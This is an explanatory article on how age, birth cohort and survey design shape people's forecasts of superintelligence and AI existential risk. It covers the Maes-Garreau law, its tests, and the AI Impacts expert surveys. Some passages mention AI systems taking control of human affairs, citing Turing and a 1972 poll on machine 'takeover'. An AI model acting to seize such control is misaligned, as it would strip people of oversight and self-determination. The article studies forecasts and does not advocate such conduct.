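# Age, culture and attitudes to AI existential risk: who expects to see superintelligence

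## What the surveys ask, and how age enters

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual field. Researchers, company leaders, forecasters and the general public disagree about whether anyone will build it, how soon, and whether it could end humanity or permanently cripple it. Pollsters and academics have surveyed all of these groups on versions of these questions, and some report the answers by age. An age gap in the results can arise in several ways, one of which involves no difference of opinion.

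### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, a lower threshold than superintelligence. The definition varies between surveys, so a predicted date for AGI means little without the definition that respondents saw.

The idea of superintelligence goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who described a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

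The singularity is a hypothesised point after which machine-driven progress becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. John von Neumann had used the word in conversation about accelerating technology, but the mathematician and science fiction writer Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that its essential feature was the creation of superhuman intelligence, without which there would only be an excess of new technology. *The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), defines it more broadly as a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Two people who say they expect "the singularity" may therefore expect different things.

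An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* describes the AI version as the hypothesis that progress in AGI could someday lead to extinction or another unrecoverable global catastrophe. Muehlhauser's timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951, before Good's essay, expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. Permanent subjection to machines would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, so a poll that mentions only extinction covers only part of what the term means.

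### Four questions that run together

"Belief in superintelligence" can mean an answer to any of four questions: whether it will happen, when, whether it would be dangerous, and what people should do about it. An answer to one does not settle the others, and the writers who shaped the subject gave quite different combinations of answers.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. His essay opened with the claim that human survival depended on building one early, so he saw a short timeline (an estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive) as good news, provided people could keep the machine under control. Kurzweil expected the singularity around 2045 and looked forward to it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* describes his vision of people merging with their machines and living extremely long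 lives.

Vinge expected superintelligence sooner and viewed the prospect much less favourably. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and he listed physical extinction among the possible results. He did not call for a ban, because he thought each advance in automation gave such a large competitive advantage that any law against it would merely ensure that someone else got there first. He thought people still had some freedom to set the initial conditions.

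He also treated whether the singularity would come and when it would come as separate questions. He conceded that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, 1993 hardware might be as much as ten billion times less powerful than the brain, and the singularity might never come. Survey questions do not always separate whether from when. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that superintelligence ever arrives, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2060 if it arrives at all. The overall chance of arrival by 2060 is then 30%. A researcher who asks only for the conditional date will record "2060" for this person, even though they think arrival by then is unlikely.

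A person can just as coherently fear superintelligence without expecting it soon. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives this century and a 45% chance of catastrophe if it does, while another gives 90% and 5%. Both put the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence this century at 4.5%, so a survey that asks only for that figure would miss their disagreement about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be.

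The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman rejects both the short timeline and the alarm. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he argues that present systems pursue objectives that people give them, and that nobody has explained how such optimisation would produce new conceptual frameworks or sustain its own improvement without human help. He wrote this days after OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, and he grants that machines will increasingly outperform people at tasks traditionally regarded as measures of intelligence. He therefore disagrees with the forecasters partly about what "intelligence" means. A respondent who shares his view could expect superhuman test results and still answer "never" when asked about superintelligence.

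The fourth question is also separate from the third. Klainerman recalls the one-sentence 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic signed it and kept building AI. The statement includes no date, probability or particular policy, so a signature reveals little about a person's timeline or which law they would vote for. Klainerman wants an academic AI consortium with enforceable protection for unpublished ideas, a proposal that has nothing to do with superintelligence.

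### Whom the pollster reaches, and which average

In a random sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of being selected. If chance is the only source of error, a result near 50% from 1,000 respondents will be within about three percentage points of the population figure in 95% of samples. For an age group of 200 people, the margin of error is about seven points. For the difference between two such groups it is about ten points, which is larger than many reported age gaps.

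An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. The pollster weights their answers so that the mix of ages, sexes and education levels matches the population. Weighting corrects only for traits the pollster measures. A 75-year-old man who fills in web questionnaires may well be more at ease with computers than most men his age, and weighting by age won't correct for that.

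Random selection does not help much if few of those selected reply. Suppose that 15% of invited researchers answer, and half of them call AI an extinction risk. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on what the other 85% think. The true share is rarely so extreme, but it cannot be worked out from the reply rate alone. The survey result can be misleading if concern about AI, or irritation with the subject, made people more likely to respond.

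The choice of average also affects the reported figure. If nine people put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 30 and 80%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by nine, is 15%, because the two highest answers raise it. Both are valid. The median describes a typical respondent and would not change if the highest answer rose from 80% to 99%, while the mean gives weight to how strongly the minority feels. Comparing one survey's median with another's mean can therefore make groups with identical views appear to differ threefold.

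### Age, cohort and period

Suppose a sound poll finds that people in their twenties are more likely to expect superintelligence than people in their seventies. There are at least two possible explanations. An age effect comes from how old people are. For example, young people may be more open to drastic change and lose some of that openness later. A cohort effect comes from when people were born and what they lived through, such as growing up with chatbots. Crooked Timber's *Pew quits the generation game* (2023) explains that members of a cohort share the experiences of their own time, but also have things in common with earlier and later generations at the same age.

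If the gap is an age effect, today's 25-year-olds will answer at 75 as today's 75-year-olds do, and the national average will move only as the population ages. If it is a cohort effect, they will keep their views, and the average will shift as older cohorts die.

A single survey cannot separate the effects of age from those of birth cohort, because everybody aged 25 in a 2026 poll was born in 2000 or 2001. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* recommends using data from many years, ideally at least fifty, so that several generations pass through the same stages of life. It applied the method to almost sixty years of US census survey data to compare how likely young adults of different generations were to be married and to move house. After adjustment for age, year, sex, race and education, the generational difference in moving house disappeared,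 but the gap in marriage remained. The model predicted that 38% of the people studied would be married if all of them had the traits peculiar to Millennials (born 1981 to 1996), against 68% if they had those of people born before 1946.

Period effects, which change attitudes at all ages at the same time, also complicate long survey series. A frightening AI incident, for example, could raise concern among both students and pensioners. Fortune (2023) reported that Pew revised its research on generations partly to account for such effects. New ideas seemed to Vinge to spread much faster than when he began writing. He wondered whether he was merely losing his imagination with age, but he saw the same thing in others, and so in effect chose a period effect over an age effect based on a few acquaintances.

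Even fifty years of polls cannot by themselves separate the effects of age, birth year and survey year, because age always equals the survey year minus the birth year. If an analyst estimates how much concern changes with each year of age, each later year of birth and each calendar year, adding any number to the first two slopes and subtracting it from the third leaves the model's fit unchanged. Analysts can separate the effects only by adding an assumption. Pew's model treats age as a smooth trend and treats generations and survey years as separate groups, and Pew warns that the assumptions behind this may not always hold. No pollster has fifty years of answers about superintelligence, so claims that young people will "grow out of" their views on AI, or keep them for life, are guesses for now.

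### The chance of living to see it

Age also matters in a way that has nothing to do with attitudes. Someone's chance of living to see superintelligence is the sum, over all future years, of the probability that it arrives in that year times the probability that the person is alive then:

P(see it) = Σ p(t) × s(t)

Here p(t) is the forecast for year t and s(t) is the chance of being alive in that year. The formula treats the two as independent.

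The following forecast is invented for illustration. It gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2045, spread evenly over the nineteen years from 2027, or about 2.6 percentage points a year. The yearly chance then halves for another nineteen years, to the end of 2064, and the remaining 25% is assigned to "never". The survival figures come from the official US life table in *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026). Of 100,000 people born, 70,090 reach 75 and 12,710 reach 94, so a 75-year-old has an 18% chance of living another nineteen years.

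| Age at the start of 2027 | Alive at the end of 2045 | Average years lived, out of 19 | Sees it by 2045 | Ever sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 97% | 18.8 | 49% | 73% |
| 50 | 85% | 17.9 | 47% | 63% |
| 75 | 18% | 11.9 | 31% | 32% |

Because this forecast gives the same probability to each year up to 2045, the sum for those years is the average number of years lived times 2.6 points. All three people hold the same forecast, 50% by 2045 and 75% ever, but the youngest is more than twice as likely as the oldest to be alive when superintelligence arrives. Most of an old person's chance comes from the possibility of an early arrival. Multiplying the 50% by the chance of being alive at the end of 2045 ignores that possibility and would give the 75-year-old only 9%.

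The median date alone is therefore not enough to estimate an old person's chance of seeing superintelligence. If the whole 50% chance of its arrival by 2045 fell in the last five years of that period, the 25-year-old's chance of seeing it by then would drop only slightly from 49%, while the 75-year-old's would fall from 31% to 15%. Sex also makes a difference at that age, since in the same life table a man of 75 has an 11% chance of reaching 95 and a woman has a 17% chance.

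Arias and colleagues publish a period life table, which applies the death rates of 2024 to an imaginary person's entire life and so misses later changes in mortality. A cohort table would include these because it follows people born in a given year. HumanProgress, quoting the Wall Street Journal, gives Social Security estimates that boys born in 2022 will live about seven years longer than the usual period figure, and girls about six. Allowing for such gains would barely change the result for the 25-year-old, since the 73% would rise only to 75% even if nobody died before 2065. The assumption that a person's survival is independent of when superintelligence arrives is shakier. If progress towards superintelligence brings better medicine, older people would gain most, while an AI disaster short of superintelligence would lower people's chances of living to see it.

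If the three people were asked whether they expect to see superintelligence in their lifetime, the two younger ones should say yes and the oldest no. A newspaper could then report a generational divide, even though all three agree on every probability. Asking for a calendar year avoids this problem, unless people's hopes of living to see superintelligence influence the year they name, as the writer Kevin Kelly proposed in his Maes-Garreau law.

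## Dated predictions and the ages of the people who made them

Kelly based his law on an observation by Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Several of her colleagues hoped to escape death by uploading (copying their minds into computers). They thought the first superhuman AI would quickly work out how, so they only had to live until it arrived. According to Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), the dates they predicted for its arrival clustered just before they could expect to die.

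### From a lecture to a law

Maes presented the pattern in a 1993 talk in Linz, Austria, titled "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Kelly's account of her method comes from her colleague, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who described the talk in his book *Flesh and Machines*. Maes took everyone she could find who had publicly predicted uploading and plotted their predicted dates against the years they would turn seventy. According to Brooks, the years matched for everyone.

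Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how many people she included, how close a date had to be to count as a match, or which date she used for people who gave several. The colleagues who hoped for uploading were all men. Maes suspected that women, who go through pregnancy and birth, might feel less need for a copy of themselves in silicon, but she could not test that idea with an all-male group.

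The journalist Joel Garreau noticed the same hope while reporting on believers in the singularity for his book *Radical Evolution*. He suggested that once people can imagine a technology being achieved, they tend to expect it within their own lifetimes, even if it would not save their lives.

Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, turned these hunches into a hypothesis. He defined the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive, and set it at one year less than that person's life expectancy. He stated his law as "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point."

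Kelly and a researcher gathered all the dated singularity predictions they could find and charted them against the predictors' birth dates. Half of the predictions placed the singularity within the predictor's lifetime, assuming the predictor lived to 100. Half is less than "most", and few people live that long. *The Maes-Garreau Law*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, concludes that Kelly's search supports only a very weakened version of the law, in which many people predict AI within their own lifetimes.

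Kelly also noted that 2040 was a popular date for several large changes, including the singularity, and called it the Maes-Garreau point of the baby boomers. He assumed they were born in about 1950 and would live about 80 years, but his own formula then puts the point at 2029. That is 11 years before 2040, so the dates match less closely than he suggested.

He offered two explanations: the wish to be saved, and the difficulty of picturing the world after one's own death, which leads people to place future events in the part of the future they can imagine. If the wish is responsible, people should predict suspiciously early dates only for welcome technologies, whereas a failure of imagination should affect dates for feared technologies too.

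### A weak version and a strong version

Kelly's wording is weaker than what Maes reported. Under the weak version of the law, the predicted date falls at any time before the predictor's death. Under the strong version, it falls near the end of the predictor's life. If A is the predictor's age, W the predicted wait in years and L the expected age at death, then:

Weak version: W < L − A

Strong version: W ≈ L − A

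With L at 80, the strong version has a 30-year-old predicting a wait of about fifty years and a 60-year-old about twenty. Each added year of age cuts the wait by about a year. If every prediction landed exactly on the expected year of death, the correlation between age and wait would be −1. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line; zero means no such relation.)

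Real predictions would miss the year of death by varying amounts. If the misses are unrelated to age, the correlation is:

r = −s / √(s² + m²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the predictors' ages, a measure of how widely they vary, and m is the standard deviation of the misses. If s is 12 years, the correlation is −0.92 when m is 5 years and −0.43 when m is 25 years.

The weak version implies no particular correlation between age and predicted wait. Suppose that people of all ages name random waits of between 15 and 25 years. Everyone under 55 then names a date before they turn 80, as the weak version predicts, and the correlation is zero. If each person instead picks a random date from the years they have left before 80, their predictions also fit the weak version, but the average wait falls by half a year for each year of age. With an average age of 45 and a standard deviation of 12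 years, the correlation is then about −0.5. A correlation near zero would therefore count against the strong version but not the weak one.

### What happened when people tested it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, paid for a literature search by Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, who found 257 predictions about AI dating from 1950 onwards. They defined predictions broadly, including philosophical arguments such as the claim that computers cannot think because they have no bodies. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, interpreted 95 of these as timelines for AI with cognitive abilities comparable to a human's, which is closer to AGI than to superintelligence.

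Kaj Sotala first posted results on the law in the comments on *AI timeline predictions*, a blog post by his co-author, Stuart Armstrong. He assumed everyone would live to 80. Of the 65 predictions he could check, 31 put human-level AI within the predictor's lifetime and 34 put it later. Some people had made several predictions, so he repeated the count using only each person's earliest. Of those 46 predictions, 19 fell within the predictor's lifetime and 27 fell later.

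Neither count supports even the weak version of the law, which says that most predictions should fall within the predictor's lifetime. But Sotala's selection was biased against the law. When he did not know a predictor's age, he included the prediction only if its date was so late that the predictor would obviously be dead. This rule excluded predictions of AI in ten years, for example, even though the people who made them would probably have lived to see the date.

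Sotala then listed the gap between the predicted date and the predictor's expected year of death for 37 predictions. Only six (16%) were within five years of the expected death. The gaps ran from 41 years before death to 184 years after it, and more than half were 19 years or longer, so the median of two years after death is not good evidence for the strong version. Armstrong and Sotala used 55 predictions in their paper, of which 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. They concluded that the evidence did not support the law.

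Choosing 80 as the age of death makes little difference to the strong version. At 70, the age Maes used, eight of Sotala's 37 dates fall within five years of the predictor's assumed death, compared with six at 80. But whether the weak version holds depends on the assumed lifespan. If everyone dies at 70, 11 of the 37 dates fall within the predictor's lifetime, compared with 18 at 80 and 27 at Kelly's 100. These recounts are approximate because Sotala had to adjust the assumed lifespan for people who were already over 80.

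A correlation avoids that problem because it stays the same when everyone's assumed lifespan changes by the same amount. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait in an edited version of the same collection, which contains 65 predictions. This means that older people expected AI very slightly sooner. Even if AI Impacts had ages for all 65 predictions, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.26 to 0.23. That range excludes the correlations of −0.92 and −0.43 in the examples above, but is consistent with a modest correlation.

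The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The gaps in Sotala's list have a standard deviation of 44 years, partly because of a few extremely late dates. If the ages have a standard deviation of 12 years, a spread that wide in the gaps would shrink the correlation to about −0.26, even if each added year of age cut the wait by a year on average. Sotala's counts are better evidence against the strong version, because they show directly that few predictors put AI near the end of their lives.

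### Why the weak version is hard to test

Over a third of the 95 predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away. A 40-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years can expect to live about two decades past that date. The prediction would fit the weak version whether it came from wishful thinking, a graph of computer speeds or a guess, so the fit doesn't show why the person chose the date.

A fairer test would shuffle the ages among the predictions and count how many dates fell within a lifetime by chance. If the real pairings put no more dates within a lifetime than the shuffled ones, there would be no sign that predictors took their own lifespans into account. A reader of Armstrong's post asked for this comparison, and someone replied that, judging by eye, the results looked roughly like random pairing. Even a proper shuffle can reveal little when nearly all the predicted dates are soon, because almost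 any pairing puts the date within the predictor's lifetime. The problem is worse for recent forecasts of AGI within ten years, which fall within the expected lifetimes of nearly everyone under 70.

Armstrong and Sotala considered another motive that could produce the cluster of predictions 15 to 25 years ahead. A predictor who chooses such a date gets credit for working on something that will soon matter, but will probably have moved on before anyone can prove the prediction wrong. This career motive would not tie the date to the predictor's death. The evidence for it is also thin. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that a sensible forecast can stay the same distance away as time passes. If the chance of a decisive breakthrough is 3.4% every year, the median wait is twenty years in 1970 and, if the breakthrough has not happened by then, still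 twenty years in 2010.

The tests may also have covered the wrong technology. AI Impacts points out that if people shift their predicted dates because they want to avoid death, the effect should be much stronger for uploading and the singularity, which might save them, than for human-level AI, which would not do so directly. That would reconcile Maes's result with the later ones, but it would also make the law much narrower than the one Kelly proposed, which covers future technology in general. Armstrong and Sotala also did not separate hopeful predictions from fearful ones, although Kelly's law applies only to favourable predictions. AI Impacts suggests testing for wishful thinking without using ages, by checking whether people who expect human-level AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

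### Problems with the data

People who think AI is close have more reason to publish a date than people who think it is centuries away. AI Impacts compared the public statements with surveys of roughly similar groups and found that the surveys' median dates were about a decade later. The differences varied widely. One survey had a median of 2085, against 2062 for comparable public statements, while interviews with AGI researchers gave a median of 2031, two years earlier than comparable statements. Elsewhere, in *AI Timelines*, the group puts the bias from optimistic experts on the scale of decades.

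This selection could hide an age effect. Suppose young people typically expect AI in fifty years and old people in twenty, but both publish only if they expect it within thirty. The published waits would then differ much less between the two groups than the private ones. The correlation of −0.017 therefore describes people who announced a date, and may not hold for everybody who had one in mind.

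Few of the predictions came with a clear probability and year, so Armstrong converted each one into a single date. He took the midpoint of any range, and if someone gave a date only for superintelligent or partial AI, he used that date unchanged. He had to decide whether a phrase such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. That choice can determine whether a prediction fits the law. If a 50-year-old says that AI will arrive "within sixty years", the midpoint falls when the predictor is 80, and the end date when the predictor would be 110.

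AI Impacts coded the statements by a different rule, recording the years by which each person implied that AI was more likely than not, or less likely than not. This raised the median date from 2030 to 2037 on one measure and 2033 on the other. The rule has its own drawback, because someone who says only that AI will obviously exist by the year 3000 is recorded as predicting 3000. AI Impacts also removed duplicates, summaries of large surveys, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years and entries that did not seem to be about general AI. It added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed. The correlation therefore comes from a reanalysis of much the same predictions that Armstrong and Sotala used, and should not count as independent confirmation.

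The best-known finding from the original dataset was a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala reported that 62 experts and 33 non-experts gave almost identical patterns of dates, and *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the claim. But Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. In another column, 62 predictions were labelled as resting on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument, so an AI researcher who gave reasons could be counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Good, Brooks and two others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

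When Armstrong compared the groups again using AI Impacts' categories, he found that 54% of AGI researchers predicted human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers, 47% of futurists and 13% of everyone else. The samples are small, but the groups now differ. The error did not affect the recorded ages, but the correction suggests checking the law within each group. If AGI researchers were younger than the rest, their optimism could hide a tendency for older people in each group to expect AI sooner.

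### A poll from 1972

An early poll gives some idea of the views of people who had not volunteered a date. In 1973 the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported on a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. The poll asked how many years it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level", as quoted in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

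Sotala's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* (2013) reports that nobody chose five years, one person chose ten, 16 chose twenty, 20 chose fifty and 26 chose more than fifty. (Müller and Bostrom print slightly different figures as percentages, but theirs add up to 62, so they are probably counts too.) Almost three quarters of the respondents chose fifty years or more. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022.

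The public statements from that period were much more optimistic. In AI Impacts' edited dataset, all six made before 1980 predicted a wait of less than thirty years. Grace (2015) notes in *Michie and overoptimism* that the poll had 63 respondents, while the original dataset contained only eleven other predictions from before 1980. Wang and Potter's collection counted the whole poll as one prediction and seems to have included it again through another paper. Anyone who used the dataset to learn what early AI researchers thought would have seen mostly the optimists' views.

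Michie's options forced a scientist who expected a wait of 35 years to choose between twenty and fifty, so the true median may have been lower than fifty. But 26 people chose more than fifty years, and any of them over 30 was placing human-level AI after their own eightieth birthday. This makes it hard to argue that AI researchers in general dated the technology to suit their lifespans. Michie did not report ages, so the predictions cannot be compared more closely with the respondents' lifespans.

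The 1972 poll also asked the computer scientists about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. A large minority therefore took the danger seriously, although the typical member of the group thought the machines were half a century away.

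### Ten predictors and their birthdays

Discussions of the law often mention well-known individuals. Ages in the table below are the year of the prediction minus the year of birth. Turing's prediction comes from Armstrong and Sotala. McCarthy's was a goal, which Open Philanthropy (2016) found in a later book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Minsky's comes from an article in Life magazine, and he later disputed the quotation. Vinge's appears in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). The dates for Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, come second-hand from *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

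| Person | Born | Prediction | Age then | Age at the predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1912 | 1950: 30% pass rate in his test of machine intelligence by 2000 | 38 | 88 |
| I. J. Good | 1916 | 1965: ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by 2000 | 49 | 84 |
| John McCarthy | 1927 | 1963: fully intelligent machine in a decade | 36 | 46 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1927 | 1970: machine with average human intelligence in 3 to 8 years | 43 | 46–51 |
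| Vernor Vinge | 1944 | 1993: means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years | 49 | 79 |
| Hans Moravec | 1948 | 1988: robots with human intelligence common within 50 years | 40 | 90 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1948 | 2005: singularity around 2045 | 57 | 97 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 1947 | 2023: AI more intelligent than people in 5 to 20 years | 76 | 81–96 |
| Dario Amodei | 1983 | 2025: AGI in 2026 or 2027 | 42 | 43–44 |
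| Leopold Aschenbrenner | about 2002 | 2024: AGI plausible by 2027 | about 22 | about 25 |

Vinge fits the strong version well. His thirty-year prediction expired in 2023, when he turned 79, and he died the following March. McCarthy, Minsky, Amodei and Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, are equally good counterexamples, because each named a date decades before the end of his expected life. Hand-picked cases can therefore support either conclusion. All ten people in the table are there because they are famous and said something quotable about AI, an even narrower selection than Wang and Potter's dataset.

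The result can depend on which of a person's predictions an analyst uses. Kurzweil also predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, when he will be 81, which puts the breakthrough at the end of a normal lifespan. If the analyst uses 2045 instead, Kurzweil will be 97, which is within his lifetime under Kelly's assumption but not under Sotala's.

Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil were all born in the 1940s, and all three named dates between 2023 and 2045, when they would be between 79 and 97. This pattern seems to fit the law, but it could also have another explanation. Kurzweil based his date on trends in technology. If people of every age drew similar dates from similar trends, those born in the 1940s would show the same pattern even if they never considered their own deaths. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher needs predictions made at the same time by people of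 different ages.

Amodei and Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, come closer to that comparison. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* attributes to Hinton a date between 2028 and 2030, based on unspecified statements from 2025. Hinton is 36 years older than Amodei, so under the strong version his date should be about 36 years earlier. The paper instead lists dates only a few years apart, and Hinton's is the later one. Two people and a second-hand table are very weak evidence, but the result is the opposite of what Maes found.

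Hinton's change of mind in 2023 is harder to interpret. He had thought that AI more intelligent than people was thirty to fifty years away or more, which at his age meant after his death. At 75 he cut the estimate to between five and twenty years, which put at least part of the range within his likely lifetime. But he presented the change as a reason for alarm, so it hardly counts as a favourable prediction. He also attributed it to the abilities of recent AI systems. To show that his age played a part, one would need to find that younger researchers who saw the same systems shortened their estimates less.

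Following one person for longer does not solve the problem, because anyone who names a date and never changes it will produce the slope that the strong version implies. Kurzweil has predicted for many years that a machine will pass the Turing test in 2029, so his predicted wait has shrunk by one year for each year he has aged.

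## Surveys of AI researchers by career stage and region

In a survey, researchers of different ages, including those who would never have published a prediction, can answer the same questions at the same time. AI Impacts runs the longest series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It collected responses for the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

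According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2042. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 18.3%, and the median was 10%.

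The survey uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to judge feasibility rather than adoption. This is stricter than most definitions of AGI but falls short of superintelligence, because the machines need only beat ordinary workers.

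The date of 2042 comes from averaging many forecasts and is not a typical respondent's estimate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes how the analysts calculated such dates in the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. If half the sample thought HLMI 90% likely by 2042 and the other half thought it 10% likely, the average would be 50%, even though no respondent gave that probability.

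| Round | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(Portfolio.hu gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round, a year earlier than Grace and colleagues.)

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely moved in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 round. Fourteen months is too short for researchers to have aged much or for many older ones to have retired, so neither age nor birth cohort explains the change. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds, and a period effect is the most natural explanation. AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two venues to six in 2023, but researchers who had published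 at the original two gave much the same answers as the rest.

The forecast dates may still be wrong. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. The AI-generated mathematics manuscripts that prompted Klainerman's essay suggest that the respondents badly overestimated how long the mathematics would take. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting.

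### Every task or every occupation

The oddest result in the series is in the last two columns of the table, where the 2024 round's forecast for full automation of labour is 56 years later than its forecast for HLMI. Full automation means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task (HLMI) should be able to do every occupation. Taken literally, the forecasts imply that some occupation will remain beyond such machines for half a century.

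AI Impacts assigns the two questions to respondents at random, so the gap doesn't come from more sceptical people answering one of them. The gap looks like a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they list some differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. A researcher who thinks a war might halt progress could therefore give a later date for automation than for HLMI without being inconsistent.

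The automation question also comes at the end of a series. Respondents first estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of an occupation that will be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for that too. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who starts from "every task". People may also think of a task as something with a clear end, but associate an occupation with years of responsibility and dealing with other people.

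A second framing effect appears within the HLMI question itself. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take to reach a given probability ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance?"), and the other half estimate the probability within a given number of years ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). In 2023, the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

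AI Impacts also estimated the date indirectly, by asking researchers what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If someone has worked in an area for ten years and thinks it has covered a third of the distance, the rest should take twenty more years at the same speed. The median result in 2023 was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the HLMI question and far below the 93 years from the automation question. This agreement mildly supports the earlier date, but the calculation assumes a constant rate of progress, and reaching human level in one area is easier than in all of them.

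Analysts who think the questions about tasks and occupations describe the same event can combine the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) pools the 2023 answers to both and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. AI Impacts' figure for the tasks question alone (HLMI) was 50% by 2047. A reader who sees only the HLMI figure will think that researchers expect human-level machines much sooner than their combined answers imply.

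The wording of a survey question can determine whether researchers expect to live to see such machines. A researcher who was 30 in December 2024 will be 48 in 2042 and 104 in 2098. The gap also limits comparisons between groups. If one survey asks Chinese engineers about tasks and another asks American engineers about occupations, a fifty-year difference between their answers may be due entirely to the wording. Comparisons within one survey are safer because the wording is the same, but they still assume that every group understands "every task" the same way.

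### Beyond human level

A separate question comes closest to covering superintelligence. Respondents estimated how likely AI is to be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. In both 2022 and 2023, the median answers were 10% for two years and 60% for thirty. A respondent who gives even odds of HLMI by 2042, and a 60% chance that vastly better machines follow within thirty years, is committed to at least a 30% chance of something like superintelligence by 2072.

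The survey also asks about a version of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, in which technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 29% of respondents in the 2016 round called this argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and 50% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median answer in both 2022 and 2023 was "about even", so the typical respondent saw an intelligence explosion as a serious possibility but did not expect one.

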